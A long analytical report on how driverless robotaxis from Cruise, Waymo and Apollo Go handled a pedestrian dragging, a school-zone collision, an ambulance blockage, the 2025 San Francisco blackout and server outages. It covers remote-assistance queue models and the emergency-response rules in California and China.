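The ADS had also lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not cause the second movement, because the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person when choosing its response to a collision. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, even though it was programmed to allow for the possibility that it had hit somebody. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

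The ADS never identified that she was under the car. It stopped because of the uneven wheels, and otherwise could have continued for up to 100 feet. It braked gently, taking three seconds to stop, while firm braking from 7.7 mph, the highest speed the car reached while dragging her, takes about 0.6 seconds.

### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote agents were contractors. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes from the following week, one of them saw the woman land on the bonnet and said "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts because one agent declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw. The notes suggest that, between them, the agents saw the collision and the later movement,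 but do not mention anyone realising the woman was under the car. Koopman goes further and thinks the agents seemed to know about the dragging almost at once.

The remote agents had no part in the decision to move, which the software made in less time than a signal takes to reach Arizona. A button for stopping the car remotely would not have helped much. If an agent had connected five seconds after the impact, with the signal delays Motional reports and a reaction time of one second, the agent's command to brake would have taken effect at about 6.4 seconds, when the ADS was already slowing the car. Harder braking might have ended the dragging a second or two sooner, but preventing it would have required the car to stay stopped until someone had looked at the scene.

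Quinn Emanuel's report describes an explanation that Cruise staff prepared for NHTSA the next morning, in which remote assistance had classed the crash as a minor collision, for which pulling over was permitted. This classification cannot be why the car moved, because the car set off before anyone in Arizona had seen the crash. But waiting for an agent might not have been enough, since an agent who believed the collision was minor might have approved the same manoeuvre. The first clip the car sent lasted three seconds and showed only the impact, although a camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. Koopman's rule would cover this case, because it requires the position of everyone nearby, including anyone under the car, to be unambiguous before the car moves.

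Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. When responders arrived six minutes later, they used the car's voice link to ask the staff in Arizona to keep the car still.

The agents' observations also spread slowly within the company. Cruise first rated the crash as minor and took two hours to raise it to the highest severity level. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer deduced from remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed NHTSA and the California DMV later that day. In those briefings, Cruise's staff tried to play the full video over a faulty internet connection and did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership and bad judgement, and says the evidence does not establish an intention to mislead. The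 DMV, which says it learned of the car's second movement from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

### What Cruise changed

On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise did not pause its whole driverless fleet until 26 October. A rare fault is unlikely to recur often, but this one could cause severe injuries, and the company could have taken the cars off the road remotely within hours.

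Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers all 950 copies of the driverless software. It describes the defect as a tendency to pull over after some collisions when the car should stay put, for example after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground. Cruise updated the collision detection software and says the new version would have kept the car stationary in the 2 October crash. It installed the update on cars with safety drivers but never regained its driverless permit in California, and General Motors later ended the robotaxi service. The remedy therefore seems never to have been tested in driverless public service.

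The update improves the software's choice between moving and staying. Koopman would add a short wait for remote staff after any detected collision, whatever the pressure to clear the road. San Francisco had applied such pressure. In a January 2023 letter, its transport authority described unplanned stops lasting from minutes to hours, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. Koopman suspects that such criticism encouraged designs that hurry out of the lane. But Cruise's agents connected within five seconds. If they had needed another 20 to check the cameras, the car would have blocked the lane for 25 seconds, much less time than the stops the city complained about.

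### A phone call before the car moves

The Santa Monica crash happened outside an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger was travelling empty at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in the queue on the other side of the street and ran across between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

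The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb further up the street, where it stayed until the police came. Waymo's Event Response Team normally handles collisions, but the NTSB does not say whether this agent was part of that team.

The car stayed where it was until a person had called for help, and then it moved. Koopman recommended a similar order of events after the Cruise crash. The agent's judgement was also easier here, because the girl had walked away from the car and was presumably visible on its cameras. Moving the car reopened a lane beside a school at drop-off time. It still carried some risk, because the girl had walked to the east kerb, on the northbound car's side of the street. Any path to the kerb had to avoid her and anyone who had come to help. Moving a vehicle also removes evidence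 of where it stopped, although this matters less when its cameras have recorded the crash.

The NTSB's account omits how much time passed between the crash, the call and the instruction to move, and whether the agent spoke to anyone at the scene first. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that NHTSA is investigating Waymo's response after the impact as well as the car's speed and caution near the school. Until one of the agencies publishes those details, the case is a good example of the right sequence but weaker evidence of how carefully the agent followed it.

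### An ambulance in Austin

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed and wounded people in Austin. A Waymo that was picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. Axios describes a bystander's video in which a woman pleads with the Waymo to go and a man says they need to get into the car.

A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video. He scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, as the company's guide for responders instructs. About half a minute later, he got into the driver's seat. He took nearly another minute, while in contact with Waymo, to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and the police say the delay had no serious consequences.

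The officer could see the ambulance, hear the siren and judge at a glance where the car would be out of the way. In Axios' account, neither Waymo nor the police say whether the car had requested help before he contacted Waymo's agents, or when an agent first saw the ambulance. Even if an agent had advised the car to back up, the ADS would have checked the path and could have kept the car stopped while people were running around it.

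Koopman told Axios that people have an "amazing ability to muddle through" unfamiliar situations, which is where machine learning does worst. A human driver would probably have backed up a few metres or mounted the kerb, without a clear plan for the rest of the turn. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports wants companies to withdraw cars that cannot handle sirens and flashing lights until the companies prove that the cars can. We can't tell from one three-minute blockage how often Waymos get in the way of ambulances, but avoiding harm here depended on the ambulance having another road to take and an officer being close by.

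### When to wait and when to clear the road

The definition of a minimal risk condition is not enough to determine what these cars should have done. Koopman points out that, despite its name, the condition requires a stable stop but not the lowest possible risk to everyone affected. A car can meet it while standing on someone's leg, as the Cruise car finally did, or while blocking an ambulance.

Whether moving or waiting is safer depends on the risk from other traffic and the length of the wait, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a car has just hit something it cannot identify, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that a person is under the car or against it. On a slow city street, the chance that another vehicle will hit the stopped car and injure somebody is 1 in 10,000 per minute. If the injuries are equally serious, moving at once is 200 times as dangerous as waiting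 for a minute. On a dark freeway, the risk from other traffic might be 1 in 100 per minute. Waiting for one minute would still be safer than moving at once, but waiting for three minutes would be more dangerous.

In Austin the car had hit nobody, so there was little danger of dragging anyone, but waiting was a risk to patients the car could not see. It makes sense for a car that may have hit a person to stay still until someone has accounted for that person, and for a car that has hit nothing to get out of the way of an emergency. Both rules need exceptions. A car on fire or stopped on a railway line may have to move before the person is accounted for, and one surrounded by a crowd may have to stay even if it is blocking an ambulance.

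### Eleven incidents

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at two University of California campuses, supports the argument that stopping is not always safe. The researchers collected 11 incidents from news reports, official documents and a state legislative hearing, and sorted them by which part of the driving software seemed to have failed (perception, planning or control). In their account, companies have designed cars to reduce their own collision risk by slowing or stopping, but have given them too little ability to recognise police officers, follow instructions or make way for others.

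Driverless cars programmed to pull over can still stop somewhere dangerous. During severe weather in Austin, several pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, until police officers moved them.

The survey shows that such failures happen, but not how often. Five of the 11 entries come from the same hearing, and one concerns a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. There is also no count of how often stopping prevented a crash, which is needed to judge whether cars stop too readily overall.

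Some of the survey's entries are failures to stop. In one, cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires, and in another a car drove away from police during a traffic stop. The survey also says a sudden stop caused more harm in the Cruise crash, but Exponent's findings indicate that the avoidable harm came when the car moved again. A designer who followed the survey's account might make cars quicker to leave a crash, which is the behaviour that led to Cruise's recall.

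Tandon and colleagues recommend cars that can understand gestures and spoken commands, with help from remote staff. In one study they cite, software recognised traffic controllers' gestures about 97% of the time, in roughly 0.6 seconds, but the conditions were controlled and the set of gestures was limited. Smoke, darkness and officers who improvise would make the task harder. The car must also determine whether the person gesturing has any authority. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and a car that obeyed anyone's gestures would be even easier to misuse. Tandon and colleagues therefore propose that the software estimate both what a gesture means and whether the person making it has authority before acting on it.

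### Phone lines, voice links and the driver's seat

Until cars can do this reliably, responders have to go through the company or drive the car themselves. California law requires companies to provide several ways of doing so. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, set out the main requirements, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the detailed rules on 28 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for the emergency-response provisions.

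| Tool | What it lets responders do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Reach the company without being at the car | 30 seconds to respond |
| Two-way voice link in the car | Talk to remote staff from beside the car | 30 seconds to respond |
| Remote immobilisation | Have a remote operator keep the car still | None announced |
| Manual override | Move the car themselves | None announced |
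| Electronic area-clearance order | Send cars out of an area and keep others away | Two minutes for the company to instruct its fleet |

The first four tools deal with one car at a time. Responders in San Francisco needed the Cruise car to stay still while they freed the woman, and a voice link was enough because the staff in Arizona followed their instructions. The officer in Austin needed to move a car, so he had to do more than talk to Waymo. He waited about half a minute for access, roughly the time California now allows for a response, and then spent longer than that taking control. A company could answer every call within 30 seconds and still leave an ambulance stuck for two minutes. A limit on the time until the car moves would be closer to what responders need, though it would be hard to enforce when a crowd is in the way.

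A person who takes manual control at the scene can see all round the car. But the car needs a steering wheel and pedals, and officers must leave other work and learn each company's procedure. An article in OFFICER.com, *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, links to a video of a Nashville officer moving a Waymo that was blocking traffic and calls the scenario "increasingly familiar". Letting any bystander drive would sometimes be faster but would make the cars easy to steal, so companies have good reason to confirm who is asking to take control, as long as they can do it in seconds.

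### Orders to clear an area

The area-clearance order, which the DMV calls an emergency geofencing directive, applies to the whole fleet. A local emergency official marks an area on a map and sends it to the company electronically. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. No other driverless car may enter while the incident lasts, and a company whose cars break the order may face restrictions on its permit or lose it.

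The company has two minutes to send the instruction, so the cars may take longer than that to get out. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one that is several streets away when the official sends the order could reach the scene before the deadline. The orders therefore suit a fire or flood that lasts for hours better than the first minutes after a shooting, when the official may not yet know which streets to close. An order would probably not have freed the car in Austin, which was already trying to leave, but it could have stopped more Waymos from arriving behind it.

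An instruction to leave can also create a hazard. The quickest way out may run over a fire hose or past people treating the injured. The servers therefore need to choose a route that avoids the scene, and each car must be allowed to wait. A car that has hit someone inside the area should not leave until a person has checked it. If the company's software applies the instruction to every car without that exception, it could repeat the mistake Cruise's cars made on their own.

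The two-minute limit is a legal requirement rather than a measured result, because the DMV announced it before the orders came into force. The new rules also require companies to report "vehicle immobilizations", including how long each one lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks. According to the Assembly's paper, a stop counts only if staff have to retrieve the car or a person has to drive it, in person or remotely. An episode like the one in Austin would count because the officer drove the car away. If a remote agent's advice had got the car moving after the same three minutes, the ambulance would have waited just as long, but the company would not have had to report an immobilisation.

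## Too many requests at once: the San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals across the city went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Many cars did so. Others stopped, sent a remote agent a request to confirm that they could go, and waited for a reply. By early evening, requests were arriving faster than agents could answer them.

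In San Francisco, late answers from remote agents caused trouble for cars all over the blackout area. Nobody has reported a wrong answer there, unlike in the Austin school bus case, where one agent's wrong answer affected one car.

### The afternoon, hour by hour

Waymo gave the CPUC its account on 30 January 2026. Two weeks later, SFMTA, the city's transport agency, gave the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it wrote with the fire, police and emergency management departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes texts, obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle, between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

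| Time | Waymo | City and emergency services |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Detects the first dark signals | |
| 2:20 p.m. | | First fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Starts returning cars to its depot because its own buildings have lost power | Dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
| 4 p.m. | Tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city | |
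| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume | |
| 5:28 p.m. | | Staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5:46 p.m. | | Lurie texts Mawakana that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Suspends the ride service | Staff ask when Waymo's field team will reach the blocked ambulance |
| 6–8 p.m. | | Reports of driverless-car incidents peak |
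| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana texts Lurie that "all locations are clear" | |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours, but Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, told a hearing in March that problems began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both may be right, because one car in front of a burning substation matters a great deal to a fire crew but would barely change a fleet-wide count of requests.

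The outage seems to have peaked well before the requests did. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* puts the first power failures at 1:09 p.m., an hour later than Waymo's first dark signals, and the peak about two hours after that. Waymo hasn't explained why requests surged only at 5 p.m. Nightfall may have made the junctions harder to interpret, and traffic had been building for hours.

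### What the stops add up to

California's regulators count a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and logged 1,593 stoppage events, nearly two per car. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's count, roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars. It also mistakes stoppage events for separate cars, reporting more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis when only 829 had driven in the area.

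Waymo says some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic signals, as the cars were waiting in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. It also says it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it got unless an expert reviews the stop. The count of 1,593 therefore probably overstates how often cars got stuck at dark junctions.

The 96% figure makes Waymo look better than it should, though, because it counts a car that drove on after two minutes the same as one that drove on after forty. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, but even if each lasted only the two-minute minimum, they would total 53 hours.

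Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the outage, that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Some of those crossings may have followed a confirmation from an agent, so the figure doesn't measure how often the cars crossed without help.

The city's count is much smaller. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mention several cars. In seven incidents, Waymos blocked vehicles run by Muni, the city's public transport service, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes its staff left many incidents unrecorded because they were busy keeping services running. It also accepts that its records can't fully separate the effects of stalled cars from those of the power cut, and that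 most of that day's extra emergency calls had nothing to do with driverless cars.

A Waymo blocked an ambulance and delayed it by 40 minutes. Another fully blocked Grant Avenue while firefighters were on their way to a working fire. At 5:32 p.m., the city had told companies to avoid that area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that day, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and one lasted 53 minutes.

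According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to first responders on the hotline, which should have let them bypass the backlog. A company that expects its cars to stall in an emergency needs hotline staff who do not also handle requests from cars.

### One cause, hundreds of requests

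Waymo introduced the confirmation check during its early deployment, "out of an abundance of caution". When the fleet was small, the check caused only a short wait. An agent looked at the junction and confirmed that the signal was dark, and the car drove on.

On an ordinary day, requests have unrelated causes, such as a double-parked van in Phoenix or unusual traffic cones in Los Angeles, so many rarely arrive together. If unrelated requests keep 20 agents busy on average, the number busy at once will seldom exceed 35. But a blackout causes hundreds of cars to request help for the same reason within the same hour.

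*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyses a remote support centre that receives its work in large batches. In its model, a batch comes from a single car, whose software simulates many possible situations ahead and sends them to agents all at once, but the paper notes that disasters can produce batches too. It shows that the backlog behaves like the water level in a reservoir, jumping when a batch arrives and falling as the agents work. Growth smooths out the load in an ordinary call centre, but when large batches grow in proportion to the number of agents, the jumps stay just as large relative to that number. So a company that doubles its cars and its agents together may run more smoothly on normal days but be no better prepared for a blackout.

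### A queue with 800 cars

A simple model, in which all the numbers are assumed, shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose that N = 800 cars are driving among dark signals and c = 70 agents are free to help them. An agent needs S = 0.5 minutes for each answer, and the car then drives for Z = 2 minutes before it reaches another junction where it needs confirmation.

Let R be the average response time, from sending a request to receiving the answer. Each car then sends one request every Z + R minutes, so the fleet sends N ÷ (Z + R) requests a minute. The agents can answer at most c ÷ S requests a minute, which is 140 here. A car doesn't send another request until it has its answer, so over time requests cannot outrun answers:

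N ÷ (Z + R) ≤ c ÷ S, and therefore R ≥ N × S ÷ c − Z.

With the assumed numbers, R is at least 800 × 0.5 ÷ 70 − 2, or 3.7 minutes, even though an agent takes only half a minute to give each answer. Every agent is constantly busy. Each car spends 3.7 of every 5.7 minutes waiting, so about 65% of the cars are waiting at any time.

If the cars drive for Z = 8 minutes between requests, the formula gives a negative number, which means the agents have time to spare. A car then waits little longer than the half minute an answer takes. The queue stays short until Z falls to just over five minutes. Below that, each minute less of driving adds a minute of waiting. This could be why Waymo's fleet coped for several hours and then stopped coping, without any dramatic event at 5 p.m.

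The example is more severe than what happened that evening. At 140 answers a minute, it would produce about 7,700 stops of over two minutes in the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended service, nearly five times as many as Waymo logged in 11 hours. The 829 cars were not all in the area at the same time, and Waymo says that only some cars stayed at junctions waiting for confirmation. But 70 agents is a high estimate, because that is how many Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later, and cars in other cities needed help too.

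### When cars block one another

A queue that agents work through in order cannot explain a 40-minute delay either, because every car in the example waits roughly the average time. The car in front of the ambulance probably needed someone to come and move it. Waymo's field staff had to drive through the same gridlock, so cars also had to wait their turn for them.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith noticed in pictures from that evening that some Waymos were blocking others. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. If an agent answers the third car in such a line first, that car still cannot move until the two ahead of it have their answers, and by then the scene may have changed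 so much that it needs to send another request.

If this happened so often that each crossing took two answers, the agents would spend a full minute on each one. The average response time in the example would rise from 3.7 minutes to 9.4. Even the cars that drive for eight minutes between requests, which the agents could keep up with before, would wait at least 3.4 minutes. Smith warned of this kind of spiral, in which poor sorting of requests makes delays worse than the shortage of staff alone would. He suggests that agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately. Waymo has since told the city that it created a triage-type system for setting priorities.

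### Alerts and earlier withdrawal

Waymo has added internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Someone must still act on an alert to shorten the queue, and the company can do this fastest by taking cars off the road. In the example, 70 agents can keep up with 350 cars, so 450 would have to park before the backlog cleared.

Cars returning to a depot also have to get through junctions without working traffic lights. A car that needs five confirmations on the way would take about 29 minutes during the backlog, compared with 12 or 13 if agents answered at once. This may be why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended service. A video that circulated that evening showed Waymos stuck outside one of the company's depots. Mawakana told Lurie that pulling over was sometimes the better choice.

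An alert at 5 p.m. might have shortened the 55 minutes before the suspension. But Waymo had known since about 3 p.m. that its own buildings had no power, and it could have started limiting the fleet then. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the hearing that the company did not immediately pause service and cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. That is a good reason to finish trips that have begun, but a weaker reason to accept new ones, since a company can refuse new requests and still complete the trips in progress.

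The decision to suspend service was harder at the time than it looks now. The electricity company's estimates for restoring power proved too optimistic, and suspending early would have left riders to find another way home while the cars could still operate. Fortune (2025) reports that Koopman called the episode a failure of operational management rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline mostly supports him, though the cars depended on the managers because their software requested confirmation.

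### More agents or fewer requests

Missy Cummings, the George Mason University professor, wants the federal government to make sure that companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The table compares extra staff with other changes to the example. The results are the best each change could achieve, because requests would arrive unevenly in practice.

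| | Cars | Agents | Minutes driven between requests | Average response | Cars waiting at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 800 | 70 | 2 | 3.7 minutes | 520 |
| Twice the agents | 800 | 140 | 2 | 0.9 minutes | 240 |
| Enough agents to answer at once | 800 | 160 | 2 | 0.5 minutes | 160 |
| Half the cars | 400 | 70 | 2 | 0.9 minutes | 120 |
| A quarter of the requests | 800 | 70 | 8 | 0.5 minutes | 47 |

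Even if an agent is always free, 160 cars are standing at junctions at any moment, because each answer takes half a minute. Staffing 90 more seats around the clock would also take 15,120 hours of work a week, or about 380 full-time employees, who would have little to do on most days. On-call agents would cost less, but they need time to log in and must already hold the right certification.

Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that the company can add agents to match demand. Cooper could not say how many people Waymo had added for surges. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood was more troubled that some agents work in the Philippines, but the longer signal delay has almost no effect on the queue of requests.

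Reducing the number of requests works better. Waymo's new blackout marker should do this, because cars that already have information about dark signals should need help less often. If the marker removed three-quarters of the requests, each car would drive for about eight minutes between requests, and the original 70 agents could keep up. Removing about 62% would be just enough for them to keep up. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to drive without the extra check.

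The safety of this change depends on how often the check prevented a mistake. If agents nearly always confirmed that the car could go, the check added little besides delay, but if they regularly held back cars that had misread a junction, Waymo has given up some protection to keep traffic moving. The company could settle the question by publishing how often agents told cars at dark signals to wait.

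### If the marker is wrong

A wrong area marker gives false information to every car in the area at once, whereas an agent who misreads a junction misinforms only one. The marker also causes cars to send fewer requests for help, so agents have less chance to notice the error.

Suppose, again using invented figures, that on a normal day one signal in 1,000 is dark and the software mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one, perhaps because of glare. When a car detects a dark signal, there is only about an even chance that the signal really is dark, so it makes sense to ask for remote help. In a marked area, a signal that appears dark almost certainly is, so the car can drive on. But if the marker is wrong and all the signals are working, then over 7,000 crossings about seven cars would treat a working signal as a four-way stop and pull out without asking, possibly in front of drivers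 with a green light. The ADS should still brake for traffic it detects, but those drivers may be approaching fast and won't expect a car to pull out.

The marker is most likely to be wrong at its edges and towards the end of an outage, when power returns to one neighbourhood before another. Even where it correctly shows that the power is out, cars relying on it can respond wrongly. On 20 December, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car needs to follow the officer instead of taking turns.

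Marking a street where the signals work can cause a crash, while failing to mark one where they are out only means that cars there request help again. A company should therefore cancel a marker more readily than it sets one. It could make each marker expire after an hour unless somebody renews it, or cancel it automatically when several cars report working signals. With hundreds of Waymos crossing the area, such reports should arrive quickly. Waymo's filing does not describe who sets the marker or what removes it.

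### Preparing for the next shared cause

A marker for power cuts does not help in other kinds of emergency. In July, after the gridlock on Independence Day, Lurie asked California for statewide standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after a storm flooded streets and several cars got stuck and held up traffic, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Extra agents would have helped little there, because they could not have made deep water passable.

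Five days later, Waymo suspended rides across the region ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Suspending rides leaves hardly any cars on the road to get stuck, but the company loses every ride it would have provided, including those on streets that stay dry. It can also take this step only when the danger is forecast.

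Koopman argues that after a badly handled blackout, regulators would be "derelict" not to demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. SFMTA has asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to have companies test them in exercises with the city. The agency also wants the number, duration and location of stoppages, which Waymo generally treats as confidential. To check the queue for remote assistance, the city would need to know how many requests arrived each minute, how long agents spent on each one and how many agents were free. Waymo could measure all three in a drill by sending its agents several hundred simulated requests at once.

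## When the link or the servers fail: Cruise in 2022 and Apollo Go in Wuhan

During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars could still reach the company, but its staff could not keep up with the cars' requests. A driverless car can also lose contact with its company altogether. On 28 June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped around San Francisco after losing touch with a company server. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police there blamed a "system failure", and five months later neither Baidu nor the authorities had explained what failed.

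### Cruise loses touch with its cars

The fullest account of the Cruise stoppages comes from the magazine WIRED, which saw the company's internal messages. Its report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says the June failure disabled the cars over a period of 90 minutes. As many as 20 of them blocked one part of the city centre, some of them stopped on pedestrian crossings. An eyewitness in another report in the database said the cars there did not move for about two hours. SFist's *GM Cruise Robotaxis Froze and Blocked SF Streets* (2022) reports that elsewhere, two groups of stopped cars trapped a bus for disabled passengers between them.

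Six weeks earlier, on 18 May, Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. Staff could not see where the cars were or talk to the riders. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, a summary of WIRED's findings, counts at least four losses of contact from May onwards. In an anonymous letter to the CPUC, a Cruise employee likewise said that the company lost contact with its driverless cars "with regularity", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Server outage causes Cruise self-driving cars to block traffic*.

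Data Center Dynamics also writes that staff had to retrieve every car by hand after the June failure. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours* (2022) describes both manual retrieval and remote assistance. This seems more likely, since agents could have helped some cars once the server was back up. None of these accounts explains why the server failed. The California DMV said it would meet Cruise to "gather additional information".

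The problem recurred in August 2023, when nearly a dozen Cruise cars blocked a street in San Francisco's North Beach after losing their internet connection for a few minutes, according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*.

### Two hours on an elevated road

Wuhan's traffic police began receiving calls about stopped Apollo Go cars at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. At least 100 cars stopped, according to a police officer in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Nobody has published an exact count. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts the fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026)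 gives about 400. The failure may therefore have stopped a tenth or a quarter of the fleet.

Some cars stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis. The doors opened normally, but some riders stayed inside because they would have had to cross fast traffic.

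One of them, a Mr Lu, told his story to a Chinese news outlet, and HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* repeats it. His car stopped in the middle of an elevated road among speeding lorries. He repeatedly called for help from the screen in the back, but each call cut off. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder. He still had nowhere safe to walk, so he waited until the police and an Apollo Go employee arrived at about 11 p.m.

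Another rider's screen told him to keep his seat belt on and expect staff within five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an employee, who blamed a network fault and let him get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

### What may have gone wrong

A lost connection to the servers is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the Wuhan stoppage. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), a commentary published 100 days after the event, states without giving a source that the cars stopped in place because they lost their link to Baidu's cloud platform.

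The riders' accounts offer some support for a fault in Baidu's servers, or in car software that depended on them. Mr Lu's car eventually drove to the shoulder, so its sensors, steering and brakes were presumably working. The other rider could talk to staff through his car, so the mobile network was carrying at least some of the car's data. But a bad software update could have produced the same pattern, and a total server failure would not explain why many cars apparently kept going.

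Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish its findings. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, and FintecDaily still had no explanation from Baidu on 5 September. Other operators therefore can't check their own systems for the same fault.

The Chinese authorities acted more forcefully than California had in 2022. Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. Later that month, the authorities told local governments to inspect their own driverless programmes and stopped issuing new licences, according to Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Licensing resumed gradually after an industry-wide review ended in late June. In early August, riders found they could request cars again in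 a few outlying districts of Wuhan. Traffic there is lighter, so another mass stoppage would do less harm, but the restart does not show the public whether Baidu has fixed the fault.

China has also issued a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) describes a late draft under which the automated driving system may not rely on remote assistance to perform the driving task and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if communication fails. The final standard sets requirements for when and how a car makes such a stop, according to *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (Global Times, 2026), which lists a Baidu company among the drafters. Requiring a stop would not have been enough in Wuhan, where the cars did stop, so the rule also has to cover where they stop.

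### What a car can do alone

Without a network connection, a driverless car can still follow its lane, brake for a pedestrian and park, and it can usually finish a route it has already received. But it cannot get a new trip, learn of a road closure or request help, and its rider may have no way to reach the company.

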